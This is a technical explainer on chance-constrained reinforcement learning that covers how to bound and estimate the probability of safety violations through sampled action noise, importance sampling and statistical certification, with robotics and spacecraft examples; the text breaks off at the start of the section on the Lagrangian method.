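# Chance-constrained reinforcement learning: bounding the probability of a safety violation and estimating it from sampled action noise

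## What it means to bound the probability of a violation

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Chance-constrained reinforcement learning also limits the probability that a run includes a violation, which is any event the designer has decided counts as a failure, such as a collision, a fall, an overloaded power line or a fuel bill above some ceiling. This probability must stay at or below the tolerated violation probability, written α, which the designer sets in advance, say at one in a hundred.

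A chance constraint requires that a violation occur with probability at most α. It is a compromise between forbidding violations entirely and limiting the average damage. The first is often impossible to meet. If wind gusts have no maximum strength, for example, every flight plan carries some risk of a crash, so a rule against all crashes would rule out flying. The second may not separate minor violations from severe ones, since a thousand scratches and one wreck can have the same average damage.

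### From heating oil to reinforcement learning

The idea came from a problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule heating oil production without knowing how cold the winter would be. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) studied the problem in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) later recalled, in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, that the first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, which credited nature with a "clairvoyant malevolence" it does not have. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but extreme weather had several times created demand beyond its resources. So the modellers wrote the policy as a rule to hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

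Charnes and Cooper posed the problem as a search for sequential decision rules in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), which is close to what reinforcement learning does now. Miller and Wagner applied the limit to the probability that several conditions hold together in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965). A short note from 1974, *Dynamic Programming and Probabilistic Constraints*, applied dynamic programming to the problem, solving it backwards from the last step. The note used a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on violations that is adjusted until the constraint holds. It also found that no weight can reach some risk levels unless one mixes policies at random.

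In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015) extended dynamic programming to handle a limit on the chance of failure over a whole mission. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) moved to learning from sampled runs, for problems too large to solve exactly.

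### The decision problem and its two constraints

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the system is in some state s. The agent picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and speed, the action a command to the wheels, and the reward its progress towards a shelf.

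A policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It may be deterministic or random. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish, and the return is the sum of rewards along it. Many authors discount the return by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The designer can also define a nonnegative cost c(s, a) for wear, energy or damage. The total cost of a rollout, C, is random even when the policy is fixed, because the system is random.

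A chance-constrained Markov decision process, or CCMDP, is the problem of maximising the expected return subject to a chance constraint, which comes in two main forms. In the first, the designer marks out a set of safe states, and the system must stay inside it for T steps:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_\pi\big(s_0,\dots,s_T \in S_{\text{safe}}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

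Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, study this form, with a cost to minimise in place of the reward. In the second, total cost must stay at or below a limit d:

$$\Pr_\pi\big(C \le d\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) uses the second form, with a discounted total. The second form includes the first as a special case, because if each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and d is zero, "total cost at most d" means "never unsafe". In practice the two behave very differently, since a robot can hit a wall in a single moment, while an energy budget runs out gradually.

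The second form is also a statement about a quantile. The (1 − α)-quantile of C is the smallest number x for which C ≤ x with probability at least 1 − α. The chance constraint holds exactly when this quantile is at most d. With α = 0.05, if we sort a hundred representative rollouts from lowest to highest C, the ninety-fifth must have C ≤ d. People in finance call this quantile value-at-risk. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train on the quantile because they found it too hard to build a training objective directly from the violation probability.

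The quantile does not measure how severe violations are. A rollout that slightly exceeds d and one that exceeds it a hundredfold each count as one violation. The usual remedy is the conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst α share of rollouts. It is never smaller than the quantile, so keeping it below d guarantees the chance constraint but is a stricter requirement. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer setting a premium wants the conditional average, while a maker of driverless cars who must guarantee an accident rate wants the quantile.

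### Why an average is not enough, and why many use one anyway

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses neither and instead limits the average total cost, E[C] ≤ d. Suppose d = 10 and the designer tolerates a total cost above 10 on at most 1% of rollouts (α = 0.01). Policy A has a cost of 2 on 95% of rollouts and 42 on the other 5%. Its average is 4, so it satisfies the constraint, yet its cost exceeds 10 five times as often as the designer tolerates. Policy B has a cost of 9 on every rollout, so it never exceeds 10. Lowering the limit on the average to 8 makes matters worse, because it rules out B and keeps A. Jung and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two roads to a destination, where the road with the lower average cost has the longer tail of very high-cost trips.

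For any cost that cannot be negative, the average does limit the tail, because Markov's inequality gives Pr(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d. But to guarantee a violation rate of at most 1% with d = 10, the average has to be at most 0.1, which rules out B and nearly every other useful policy. For some missions, the average is the wrong quantity to bound. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Mars rover, where one violation can be catastrophic.

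People keep using averages mostly because the mathematics is convenient. Let the occupancy measure x(s, a) be the expected number of times, discounted if necessary, that the agent takes action a in state s. Expected reward is the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a), and expected cost is the sum of x(s, a) · c(s, a). The occupancy measure only has to satisfy the rule that arrivals in each state match departures, which is also linear. With known transition probabilities, the problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves reliably.

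Expected costs also make learning easier, because reward minus a weight times cost is just another reward, and an ordinary algorithm can train on it. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give this fit between cost and reward as a reason expected costs are popular. Of the seven common kinds of constraint they review, three limit an expectation, three require safety with probability one, and only the joint chance constraint allows violations up to a stated probability. Their table of representative work lists more than twenty entries for the expected total cost and four for the joint chance constraint.

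The convenience does not carry over to a limit on accumulated cost, and a two-step example is enough to show why. At each step the agent chooses between a cautious action that costs nothing and a fast one that costs 6, and the limit on the total is 10. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Chance of the fast action at each step | Average total cost | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss one coin, then repeat the same action | 50% | 6 | 50% |
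| Toss a fresh coin at each step | 50% | 6 | 25% |
| Toss one coin, then do the opposite | 50% | 6 | 0% |

All three have the same frequencies, so the violation probability cannot be computed from the frequencies alone. The example also shows what Lu and Yi mean by calling the set of acceptable policies nonconvex. Neither "fast, then cautious" nor "cautious, then fast" ever violates the limit, but averaging their action probabilities at each step gives the fresh-coin policy, which violates it a quarter of the time.

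### One step at a time, or the whole run

A designer who limits the probability of a violation to 1% must specify whether the limit applies to each time step separately (a per-step constraint) or to the chance of any violation during the whole run (a joint constraint). If each of 100 steps carries an independent 1% risk, the per-step limit is met, but the probability of at least one violation during the run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

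Per-step constraints are useful for systems that run indefinitely. Schmid and colleagues point out that over an infinite horizon the probability of staying safe throughout is zero under mild assumptions, so no policy could meet a joint constraint. For a task that ends, they argue that the guarantee should generally cover the whole run. That seems right, because a passenger cares much more about the chance of a crash during the trip than about the chance in each tenth of a second.

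Joint constraints are harder to handle, and the traditional method is to use the union bound (Boole's inequality), which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. A designer can therefore divide α among the steps and limit the probability of a violation at each step to its share. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this division, which it calls risk allocation. The per-step limits form a surrogate constraint, an easier condition that guarantees the original one when it is met.

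How conservative the surrogate is depends on how strongly violations at different steps are correlated. Suppose α = 1% over 100 steps, with 0.01% allowed at each. If the steps are independent and each uses its full allowance, the true joint risk is 0.995%, close to the 1% allowed. If instead whatever makes one step unsafe makes all of them unsafe, as a failed brake might, the true joint risk is only 0.01%. The constraint is then a hundred times stricter than necessary, and the agent gives up reward for more safety than was required. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) attributes such conservatism to two causes, correlation and a poor division of the risk. Real trajectories are strongly correlated, since a robot in a ditch at one step is usually still there at the next.

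### When a run ends at its first violation

That ditch points to a way out. The sum in the union bound has a simple meaning: it equals the expected number of unsafe steps in a run. In symbols, with N for that number,

$$\Pr(\text{any violation})\ \le\ \sum_{t}\Pr(s_t\ \text{unsafe})\ =\ \mathbb{E}[N].$$

The two sides of the inequality differ only because a run that spends twenty steps in the ditch counts twenty times on the right and once on the left. If the run stops at its first violation, N can only be 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability that it equals 1, and the inequality becomes an equality. Suppose the risk of failing is 2% at the first step, 3% at the second and 1% at the third, each among runs that have survived the earlier steps. The expected count is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.01, about 5.9%, which is also the probability of failing at any of the three steps.

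Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove a version of this equivalence. In their construction, an agent that leaves the safe region enters a state with cost 1, then moves to a final state with cost 0 and stays there. The chance constraint becomes an expected-cost constraint with limit α, so linear programs and existing learning algorithms can be used again. This removes part of the supposed difficulty of chance constraints for collisions, falls and other events that can be identified at a single moment. The real system does not have to stop after a violation. Schmid and colleagues add a binary variable to the state, which starts at 1, drops to 0 when the system first leaves the safe set, and stays there. Its expected final value is the probability of a safe run.

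Wagener and colleagues discount costs, so a violation at step t counts as γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as about 0.37 of a crash. They therefore bound a weighted average of the violation probabilities over short and long horizons, which an agent can satisfy more easily by postponing crashes without preventing them. Chow and colleagues leave the discount out of their chance-constrained problem because, they argue, a future threat often matters as much as a present one. Bounding the probability of a violation within T steps requires undiscounted costs.

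A correct reduction can still produce unwelcome behaviour. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that meet the constraint by deliberately giving up on some runs. In its smallest example, doing nothing has zero cost and always ends unsafe, while trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the designer requires only 25% safety, the lowest-cost policy tries on half the runs and does nothing on the rest. In a simulated delivery task with a required success rate of 60%, the standard policy abandoned some deliveries and took a long, safe route on the others. Its successful runs cost 21.8 on average, compared with 19.7 for a policy that minimised the cost of safe runs alone.

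An agent can gain by failing if failure ends further penalties, for instance if a crash stops the penalties for using fuel. In the setting of Wagener and colleagues, rewards are never negative and stop at the first violation, so a crash cannot increase the total reward by ending the episode.

A limit on accumulated cost does not reduce in the same way. Whether the next unit of cost breaks the limit depends on how much cost the agent has already accumulated, which the ordinary state does not include. The state must therefore also include how much more cost is allowed, which makes the problem larger.

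### What is random

The probability of a violation depends on which sources of randomness are counted, and authors do not always count the same ones. The most familiar source is the environment, such as wind, other drivers, or tomorrow's demand for electricity. A random policy adds more randomness when it samples actions.

Exploration noise is randomness that the designer adds to actions during training so that the agent tries alternatives. The designer usually removes it after training, which changes the probability of a violation. A robot that has learned to pass ten centimetres from a wall may have hit that wall many times in training and still be safe in use.

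State-estimation error arises when the agent acts on a measurement or estimate of the state. These errors tend to persist, since a navigation filter that misplaces the robot by half a metre now will probably still misplace it a moment later. Computing the violation probability requires tracking the true state and the estimate together, though the policy can use only the estimate.

Uncertainty about the model is different from randomness in the system. The transition probabilities may be fixed but unknown, and more data reduces that uncertainty without making the system less random. The terminology can be confusing. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes that some authors use "chance-constrained Markov decision process" for a problem with uncertain cost or reward parameters.

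That leaves execution noise, the random error between the action that the agent commands and the action that the machine carries out. A thruster fires slightly too long, or a wheel slips. If the agent commands a and the machine executes a + ε, where the error ε has probability p(ε), then averaging over the error gives a new set of transition probabilities:

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s, a)\ =\ \sum_{\varepsilon} p(\varepsilon)\, P(s' \mid s, a+\varepsilon),$$

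with an integral in place of the sum when the error is continuous. Take a robot on a narrow ledge that always moves exactly as its wheels turn. It commands "forward", but 5% of the time the wheels turn left, over the edge. In the new process, "forward" simply leads over the edge with probability 5%. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are commands, and every definition above applies to it, provided that rewards and costs that depend on the executed action go through the same averaging.

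Each step needs a new error, drawn from a distribution that depends only on the current state and command. A wheel that pulls left for the whole run violates this condition, so the state has to include the wheel's bias.

Execution noise makes rollouts differ, so the violation probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even when the dynamics and policy are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. Without that noise, every rollout would be identical and the probability would be either 0 or 1.

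## Estimating a violation probability by sampling perturbed actions

In a simple example, a machine has one control and its task lasts one step. The agent commands a number a, and the machine executes u = a + ε, where ε is Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.1. An executed action above 1 is a violation. Larger actions earn more reward, so the best command is the highest one that the chance constraint allows.

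This case has an exact answer. The violation probability is

$$p(a)\ =\ \Pr(a+\varepsilon>1)\ =\ 1-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{1-a}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. For α = 0.05 the command has to stay 1.645 standard deviations below the limit, so the highest permitted command is 1 − 0.1645 = 0.8355. An agent that ignored the error and commanded 1 would violate the limit half the time.

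Realistic problems rarely have such a formula. The error passes through a simulator of tyres or orbits, often over hundreds of steps. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) calls the joint probability and its gradient "nearly intractable". The usual substitute is Monte Carlo estimation, in which one simulates many random runs and counts those that violate the safety constraint.

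### Drawing errors and counting

The procedure for a given command or policy is:

1. Draw an error ε from the noise model.
2. Add it to the commanded action.
3. Simulate what follows. In a longer task, draw a new error at every step until the run ends.
4. Record 1 if the run included a violation and 0 if it did not.
5. Repeat N times with independent errors, and divide the number of ones by N.

*Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) perturbs thruster commands in this way, using an error that grows with the size of the thrust.

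At the command 0.8355, a draw counts as a violation only if the error exceeds 0.1645. Suppose the first ten errors are −0.04, 0.11, 0.02, −0.13, 0.18, 0.06, −0.09, −0.01, 0.07 and −0.15. Only the fifth is large enough, giving an executed action of 1.0155, so the estimate is 10%, twice the exact value. Ten draws are far too few, because about 60% of such batches contain no violation at all. With 1,000 draws, the count averages 50 and is between 37 and 63 about 95% of the time, so the estimate is usually between 3.7% and 6.3%.

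### What the estimate costs

The typical size of the estimate's error, its standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true probability. Estimating a probability near 5% to within one percentage point at that confidence takes about N = 1,825 runs, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

Small probabilities require many more runs to estimate, because an error of one percentage point is too large to be useful when the probability itself is 0.1%. The error should instead be measured relative to p, which makes it roughly 1/√(Np). Since Np is the expected number of violations, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 violations, or about 100,000 runs at p = 0.001. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) works through the same arithmetic for a four-legged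 robot, the Go2, that fails in about 0.036% of runs. One failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and 100 failures take about 280,000. At that rate, fifty trials on a physical robot would have less than a 2% chance of including a failure.

Often the designer only needs evidence that p is below some limit. A policy with violation probability p completes N independent runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were 1%, 299 runs without a violation would occur just under 5% of the time, so observing them shows with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 such runs.

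| Limit on the violation probability | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

### Two different percentages

The table contains two kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse. The limit in the left column, α, is the share of future runs that may go wrong. The confidence level describes how reliably a series of test runs would detect a policy that breaks this limit. The same policy can meet α = 1% with a confidence of 95% or 99.9%, depending on the evidence from the test runs.

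Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more runs, while cutting α by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. A designer who can do a few more runs might as well ask for high confidence.

Papers also use δ for different quantities, which adds to the confusion. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, write ε for the level of violation and δ for the confidence, while Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use δ for the tolerated violation probability.

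Failing this test is weak evidence that a policy exceeds the 1% limit. A policy that violates in 0.5% of runs, half the limit, completes 299 runs without a violation only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows a few violations would pass such a policy more often. At most one violation in 473 runs, or at most two in 628, also gives 95% confidence that p is below 1%, and the 0.5% policy would pass the 628-run test 39% of the time. Guarantees for a whole learning algorithm, rather than one finished policy, need the formal bounds presented later.

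### Which way to change the command

Counting gives the violation probability of one policy. To improve the policy, a training algorithm also needs the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes with the command. In the example, the gradient is 1.03, the height of the bell curve at the limit. Raising the command by 0.01 therefore adds about one percentage point to the violation probability.

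We cannot estimate this by holding the sampled errors fixed and measuring how each record changes when we change the command slightly, because each record is a step function of the command. For the run with the error 0.06, the record is 0 for every command up to 0.94 and 1 for every command above it. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The average of any number of these slopes is also zero, so differentiating through the simulation would give an estimate of zero for the command's effect on safety.

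The score-function gradient, also known as the likelihood-ratio gradient, avoids this problem by differentiating the probabilities of the executed actions and leaving the record alone. Write f(u; a) for the bell curve centred on a. Then

$$p(a)=\int \mathbf 1\{u>1\}\,f(u;a)\,du ,$$

where the symbol **1**{u > 1} is the 0-or-1 record. It does not depend on a once u is fixed, so only f needs differentiating. The derivative of f is f times the derivative of its logarithm (the score), which for a Gaussian is (u − a)/σ². Hence

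$$p'(a)\ =\ \int \mathbf 1\{u>1\}\,\frac{u-a}{\sigma^2}\,f(u;a)\,du\ =\ \mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1\{a+\varepsilon>1\}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\Big].$$

The last expression is an average over runs, so the agent can estimate it from the samples it already has. Each violating run contributes its error divided by σ², and each safe run contributes zero. At the command 0.8355, the errors in violating runs average 0.206, and dividing by σ² = 0.01 gives 20.6. Violations make up 5% of runs, so the average over all runs is 0.05 × 20.6 = 1.03, which is the correct value.

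The estimate is noisy because nineteen samples in twenty are zero and the twentieth is around 20. The standard deviation per sample is 4.57, more than four times the quantity being estimated, so estimating the gradient to 10% accuracy takes about 2,000 samples for each state and each policy update. If the command is lowered to 0.691, where the violation probability is 0.1%, the same accuracy takes about 100,000 samples. Practical algorithms use much rougher gradients and rely on many small updates to average out the noise.

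A policy with parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, computes the command from the state. By the chain rule, multiplying this gradient by the derivative of the command with respect to θ gives the gradient with respect to θ. The simulator can be a black box, but the density of the noise must be known. Chen and colleagues extend the derivation to whole runs. With the simplest form of the estimate, the policy changes only after a run in which every step was safe.

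One of two common ways to reduce the noise is a control variate, which *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) describes as subtracting a correlated correction whose mean is zero. Here ε/σ² has mean zero, so subtracting a fixed multiple of it from every sample does not change the estimate's expected value. The best multiple, about 0.22, reduces the number of samples needed from 2,000 to about 1,500.

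The other approach is to replace the step with a slope. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* uses a smooth approximation to the 0-or-1 record for its gradients, but still estimates the probability by counting safe runs. The gradient of the approximation converges to the true one as the curve steepens. In the example, if the record rises in a straight line from 0 at u = 0.95 to 1 at u = 1.05, the gradient is 1.10, about 7% too high, and the standard deviation falls to 3.1. A slope a fifth as wide almost removes the bias but raises the standard deviation to 7.1, because only the 2% of samples that land on the slope contribute to the gradient. This method also needs a differentiable simulator, which the score function does not.

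### Making violations less rare

When violations are rare, nearly all the computation goes into runs that end safely. Importance sampling draws the noise from a distribution that causes more violations, then gives each violation less weight. A sample's weight is its probability density under the true noise distribution divided by its density under the distribution it was drawn from.

The command 0.691 has a violation probability of 0.1%. If we sample the executed action from a bell curve centred on the limit of 1 instead of on 0.691, with the same spread, half of the samples violate the limit. A sample exactly at the limit has a weight of 0.0084, and one at 1.1 has a weight of 0.0004. Adding up the weights of the violating samples and dividing by the total number of samples gives 0.001 on average, which is the correct probability. A relative standard error of 10% then takes about 350 samples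 instead of 100,000.

In this example, it was easy to see where to put the curve. In general, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) explains, the best sampling distribution contains only failures, each in proportion to its ordinary probability, but its formula includes the failure probability we are trying to estimate. The paper's method therefore works in rounds, repeatedly sampling and shifting the distribution towards the failures it finds. The first round is the difficult one, because a batch without failures gives no direction to shift in. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in a separate stage before fitting the sampling distribution closely.

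A poorly chosen sampling distribution can be worse than no importance sampling. If the new distribution in the example is too narrow, with a standard deviation below about 0.071, large errors are sampled so rarely and weighted so heavily that the estimate has infinite variance. It may look stable for thousands of samples and then jump. The standard protection is to draw a fixed share of the samples from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound its weights when certifying a failure probability. Lorek and colleagues constrain their distribution so that the variance is finite, but they caution that an estimate from a fixed number of samples can still be unstable.

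Long runs cause another problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at its steps. Suppose the sampler shifts the error by half a standard deviation at each of 100 steps. The weights of all runs still average 1, but half of them are below 0.000004. The average depends on a few huge weights that a sample of realistic size will probably miss. Shifting the error only at the steps where a violation is likely helps, if those steps are known.

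Estimation can still work for long sequences. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs from language models, which produce text through a long chain of random choices. The method changes the model's parameters to make the event more likely, and limits the change when the estimate becomes unstable. In the most verifiable tests, for events with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain counting with the same amount of computation.

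The shortage of violations also affects training. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safety paradox" in which a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, so its estimate of which states are dangerous gets worse. The paper aims for zero violations, which is stricter than a chance constraint, but any method that learns from violations faces the same shortage when α is small.

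Their solution is to train a second policy to violate the constraint. When more than 95% of recent states appear safe, this policy collects half of the data in place of the main policy, so the total number of samples does not grow. Importance weights correct for the difference between the two policies. These weights are products over steps and can underflow to zero, so training also penalises the second policy for straying too far from the main policy.

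Yang and colleagues tested this on 14 simulated navigation and locomotion tasks. In most of them, adding the second policy produced about ten times as many violating samples in the training data. The method had the lowest violation cost of the nine algorithms compared, and its return was nearly tied for the highest. The theory behind the paradox shows only that an upper bound on the estimation error grows, which doesn't mean the error itself grows. The measurements are more convincing, because on 100,000 states in each of four tasks, the errors clustered much more tightly around zero with the second policy than without it. The method is meant for simulators because it causes violations on purpose.

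### When the noise model is wrong

All of these estimates depend on drawing errors from the right distribution. Suppose the designer believes that σ is 0.1 and chooses the command 0.8355, but the machine's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The violation probability is then 20.5% instead of 5%. More simulation with σ = 0.1 would not reveal the mistake, because even a million runs would give an estimate within about 0.04 percentage points of 5%.

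The damage depends on the kind of mistake and on how small α is:

| True errors | Command chosen for 5% | Command chosen for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 5% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation 0.11 instead of 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.25% |
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 20.5% | 6.1% |
| Mean 0.05 instead of 0 | 12.6% | 0.48% |
| Same mean and standard deviation, but uniform | 2.5% | 0% |

A 10% mistake in the standard deviation raises the 5% risk by about a third and multiplies the 0.1% risk by two and a half. The last row shows that the risk also depends on the shape of the distribution, even when the mean and standard deviation are correct. A uniform error with this spread never exceeds 0.173, so it cannot push the more cautious command over the limit. For small α, the estimated risk depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where engineers usually have the least data.

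A policy that can correct itself is less fragile than a single command. Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to steer a simulated spacecraft from Earth to Mars with an uncertain starting state but no random disturbances on the way, then added them in testing. The policy still met every requirement with disturbances 15 times their nominal size. It first failed one, a limit on the spread of arrival states, at about 30 times. At 60 times, only 61% of the simulated craft arrived close enough to Mars. The nominal disturbance was evidently mild, since removing it hardly changed the results, but feedback must account for much of the tolerance. The policy measures how far the craft has drifted and adjusts the next manoeuvre to compensate, whereas the one-step example has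 no later action that could correct an error.

Prashant and Easwaran explicitly assume that trajectories sampled in training are representative of those in deployment. They call this assumption "trivial". It is common, but the table suggests that it deserves at least as much attention as the number of samples.

### Why the final test needs fresh samples

Even with a perfect noise model, the runs used to train a policy make it look safer than it is. Suppose a designer draws 100 errors once and picks the highest command that produces no more than five violations among them. The violation rate in training is then exactly 5%, but the true violation probability averages 5.9% and exceeds 5% in about 62% of such designs. This happens because the designer chose the command to fit those 100 errors, and new errors will be different.

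Choosing the best of several policies has the same effect. If twenty policies each violate in 2% of runs, and each gets 100 test runs, the chance that at least one shows no violations is 94%. Statistical theory can correct for such choices when a policy has few parameters, but a neural network has thousands. The simple remedy is to fix the policy first and then test it on runs not used to choose it.

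Chaudhary and colleagues follow this practice. They used 512 simulated spacecraft at a time in training and recomputed their final statistics on 100,000 independent ones. Lu and Yi's chance-constrained method learns from 0-or-1 violation records. It estimates a candidate policy's violation probability on fresh trajectories and accepts the policy only if the upper confidence bound is within the limit. Otherwise the algorithm returns "unresolved". This label is accurate because one violation in 299 runs, for example, does not establish whether p is below or above 1%.

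*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds the fresh test into the training loop. It combines statistical model checking, which is verification by random simulation, with evolution strategies, which train a policy by randomly changing its parameters and moving towards the changes that score best. Evolution strategies do not need the simulation's derivative, so they work even though the violation record jumps instead of changing smoothly.

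The algorithm first trains a policy on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. It then draws new scenarios and checks whether the policy breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated minimum return in any of them. It adds the scenarios that expose a failure to the training set and resumes training. When a verification round finds no failures, the algorithm certifies with at least 99% confidence that the policy's probability of failure in a new scenario is at most 1%. If the computing budget runs out first, the algorithm issues no certificate.

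Repeated testing could undermine this guarantee, just as testing twenty policies does, because a bad policy given enough attempts will eventually pass by luck. The test appears strict enough to keep this risk small. By the calculation above, 459 clean runs would suffice for a single test at these levels, but Curcio and colleagues report that a policy has to pass well over 1,000 in a row. A policy with a 1% failure rate would pass 1,000 in a row about once in 23,000 attempts, so the total chance of a false certificate would stay below 1% even after 200 rounds of verification.

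The experiments used simulated walking, hopping and swimming bodies, among others. The noisy versions added Gaussian errors to both the sensor readings and the executed actions, with a standard deviation of 1% (for actions, 1% of the actuator range). SMC-ES produced certified policies for all 12 noisy tasks, though noise usually lowered the return it could certify. For a humanoid that has to walk without falling, the guaranteed minimum return fell from 12,240 to 10,978. Training with noise took more iterations but fewer rounds of verification, presumably because the noise had already exposed the policy to many situations that would otherwise have appeared as failures.

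For comparison, Curcio and colleagues ran the safety part of the test, without added noise, on 25 published policies from standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and only 6 passed. The comparison is a little unfair because those policies were trained with staying upright as a reward, not a requirement, but it shows that a high average return is a poor guide to failures at the 1% level. They overstate their result when they write that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", because their certificate allows it to fall in up to 1% of scenarios.

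Producing the certificates takes a lot of computation. The humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or an estimated 10,900 hours on one. Standard algorithms take between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics card for the same task. Most of the difference comes from evolution strategies, which need many more simulations than gradient methods, so a designer could keep the fresh-sample test and train with less computation.

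A certificate from a simulator still depends on the simulator's noise model. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) tested certified policies on real hardware, a cart that balances a pole and a four-rotor drone. In simulation, these policies passed verification, while a standard algorithm failed in 13.7% of cart scenarios and 8.6% of drone scenarios. Adding a weight on violations to that algorithm cut the cart's rate to 2.6% but raised the drone's to 47.6%. On the real machines, with a powerful fan blowing at them, the policy trained with sensor and actuator noise generally settled the cart fastest and flew the drone with the smallest tracking error. These hardware trials measured accuracy and speed. Confirming a violation rate below 1% on the drone itself with 95% confidence would have required 299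 flights without a violation.

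## Car following and robot navigation: training against a sampled constraint

A training algorithm can use sampling to estimate how often the current policy fails and roughly how to change it so that it fails less. The algorithm also needs a weight that sets how strongly each update favours safety over reward. If the weight is too small, the policy breaks the chance constraint, and if it is too large, the policy gives up reward for more safety than the constraint requires. Researchers worked out the main ways of setting this weight between 2005 and 2024, largely on simulated cars and small robots. Newer work still builds on these methods, although the scores from those years are out of date.

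### From a fixed penalty to an adjustable weight

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward at each failure discourages failures, but Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, objected that the designer cannot tell what failure probability a given penalty will produce. Suppose the reward for the one-step machine from the previous section equals the command, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A penalty of 0.5 then leads to a violation probability of 12%, and a penalty of 2 leads to 2.1%. Getting 5% takes a penalty of 0.97, which a designer would be unlikely to guess. Geibel and Wysotzki also thought that some harms do not belong in the reward at all. In a chemical plant, the reward might be the yield, and a penalty for an explosion would then measure human lives in units of product.

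Their 2005 algorithm uses simulated runs to learn separate predictions, for each state, of the expected return and the risk that the run will end in an error state. The policy maximises ξ times the return, minus the risk, and the algorithm raises ξ until the risk exceeds the designer's limit. The algorithm leaves the reward unchanged, although later papers sometimes describe it as adding a penalty to the reward.

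Geibel and Wysotzki tested the algorithm on a tank that feeds a distillation column. The inflow was random, the outflow had to stay near a set value, and the level and concentrations had to stay within limits with a chosen probability. Others had already solved this problem by assuming linear dynamics and Gaussian inflows. The learning algorithm needed neither assumption, but it was not guaranteed to converge when the states were continuous.

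### The Lagrangian method step by step

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight while the policy is learning. It combines the expected return J and the violation probability p into one objective,

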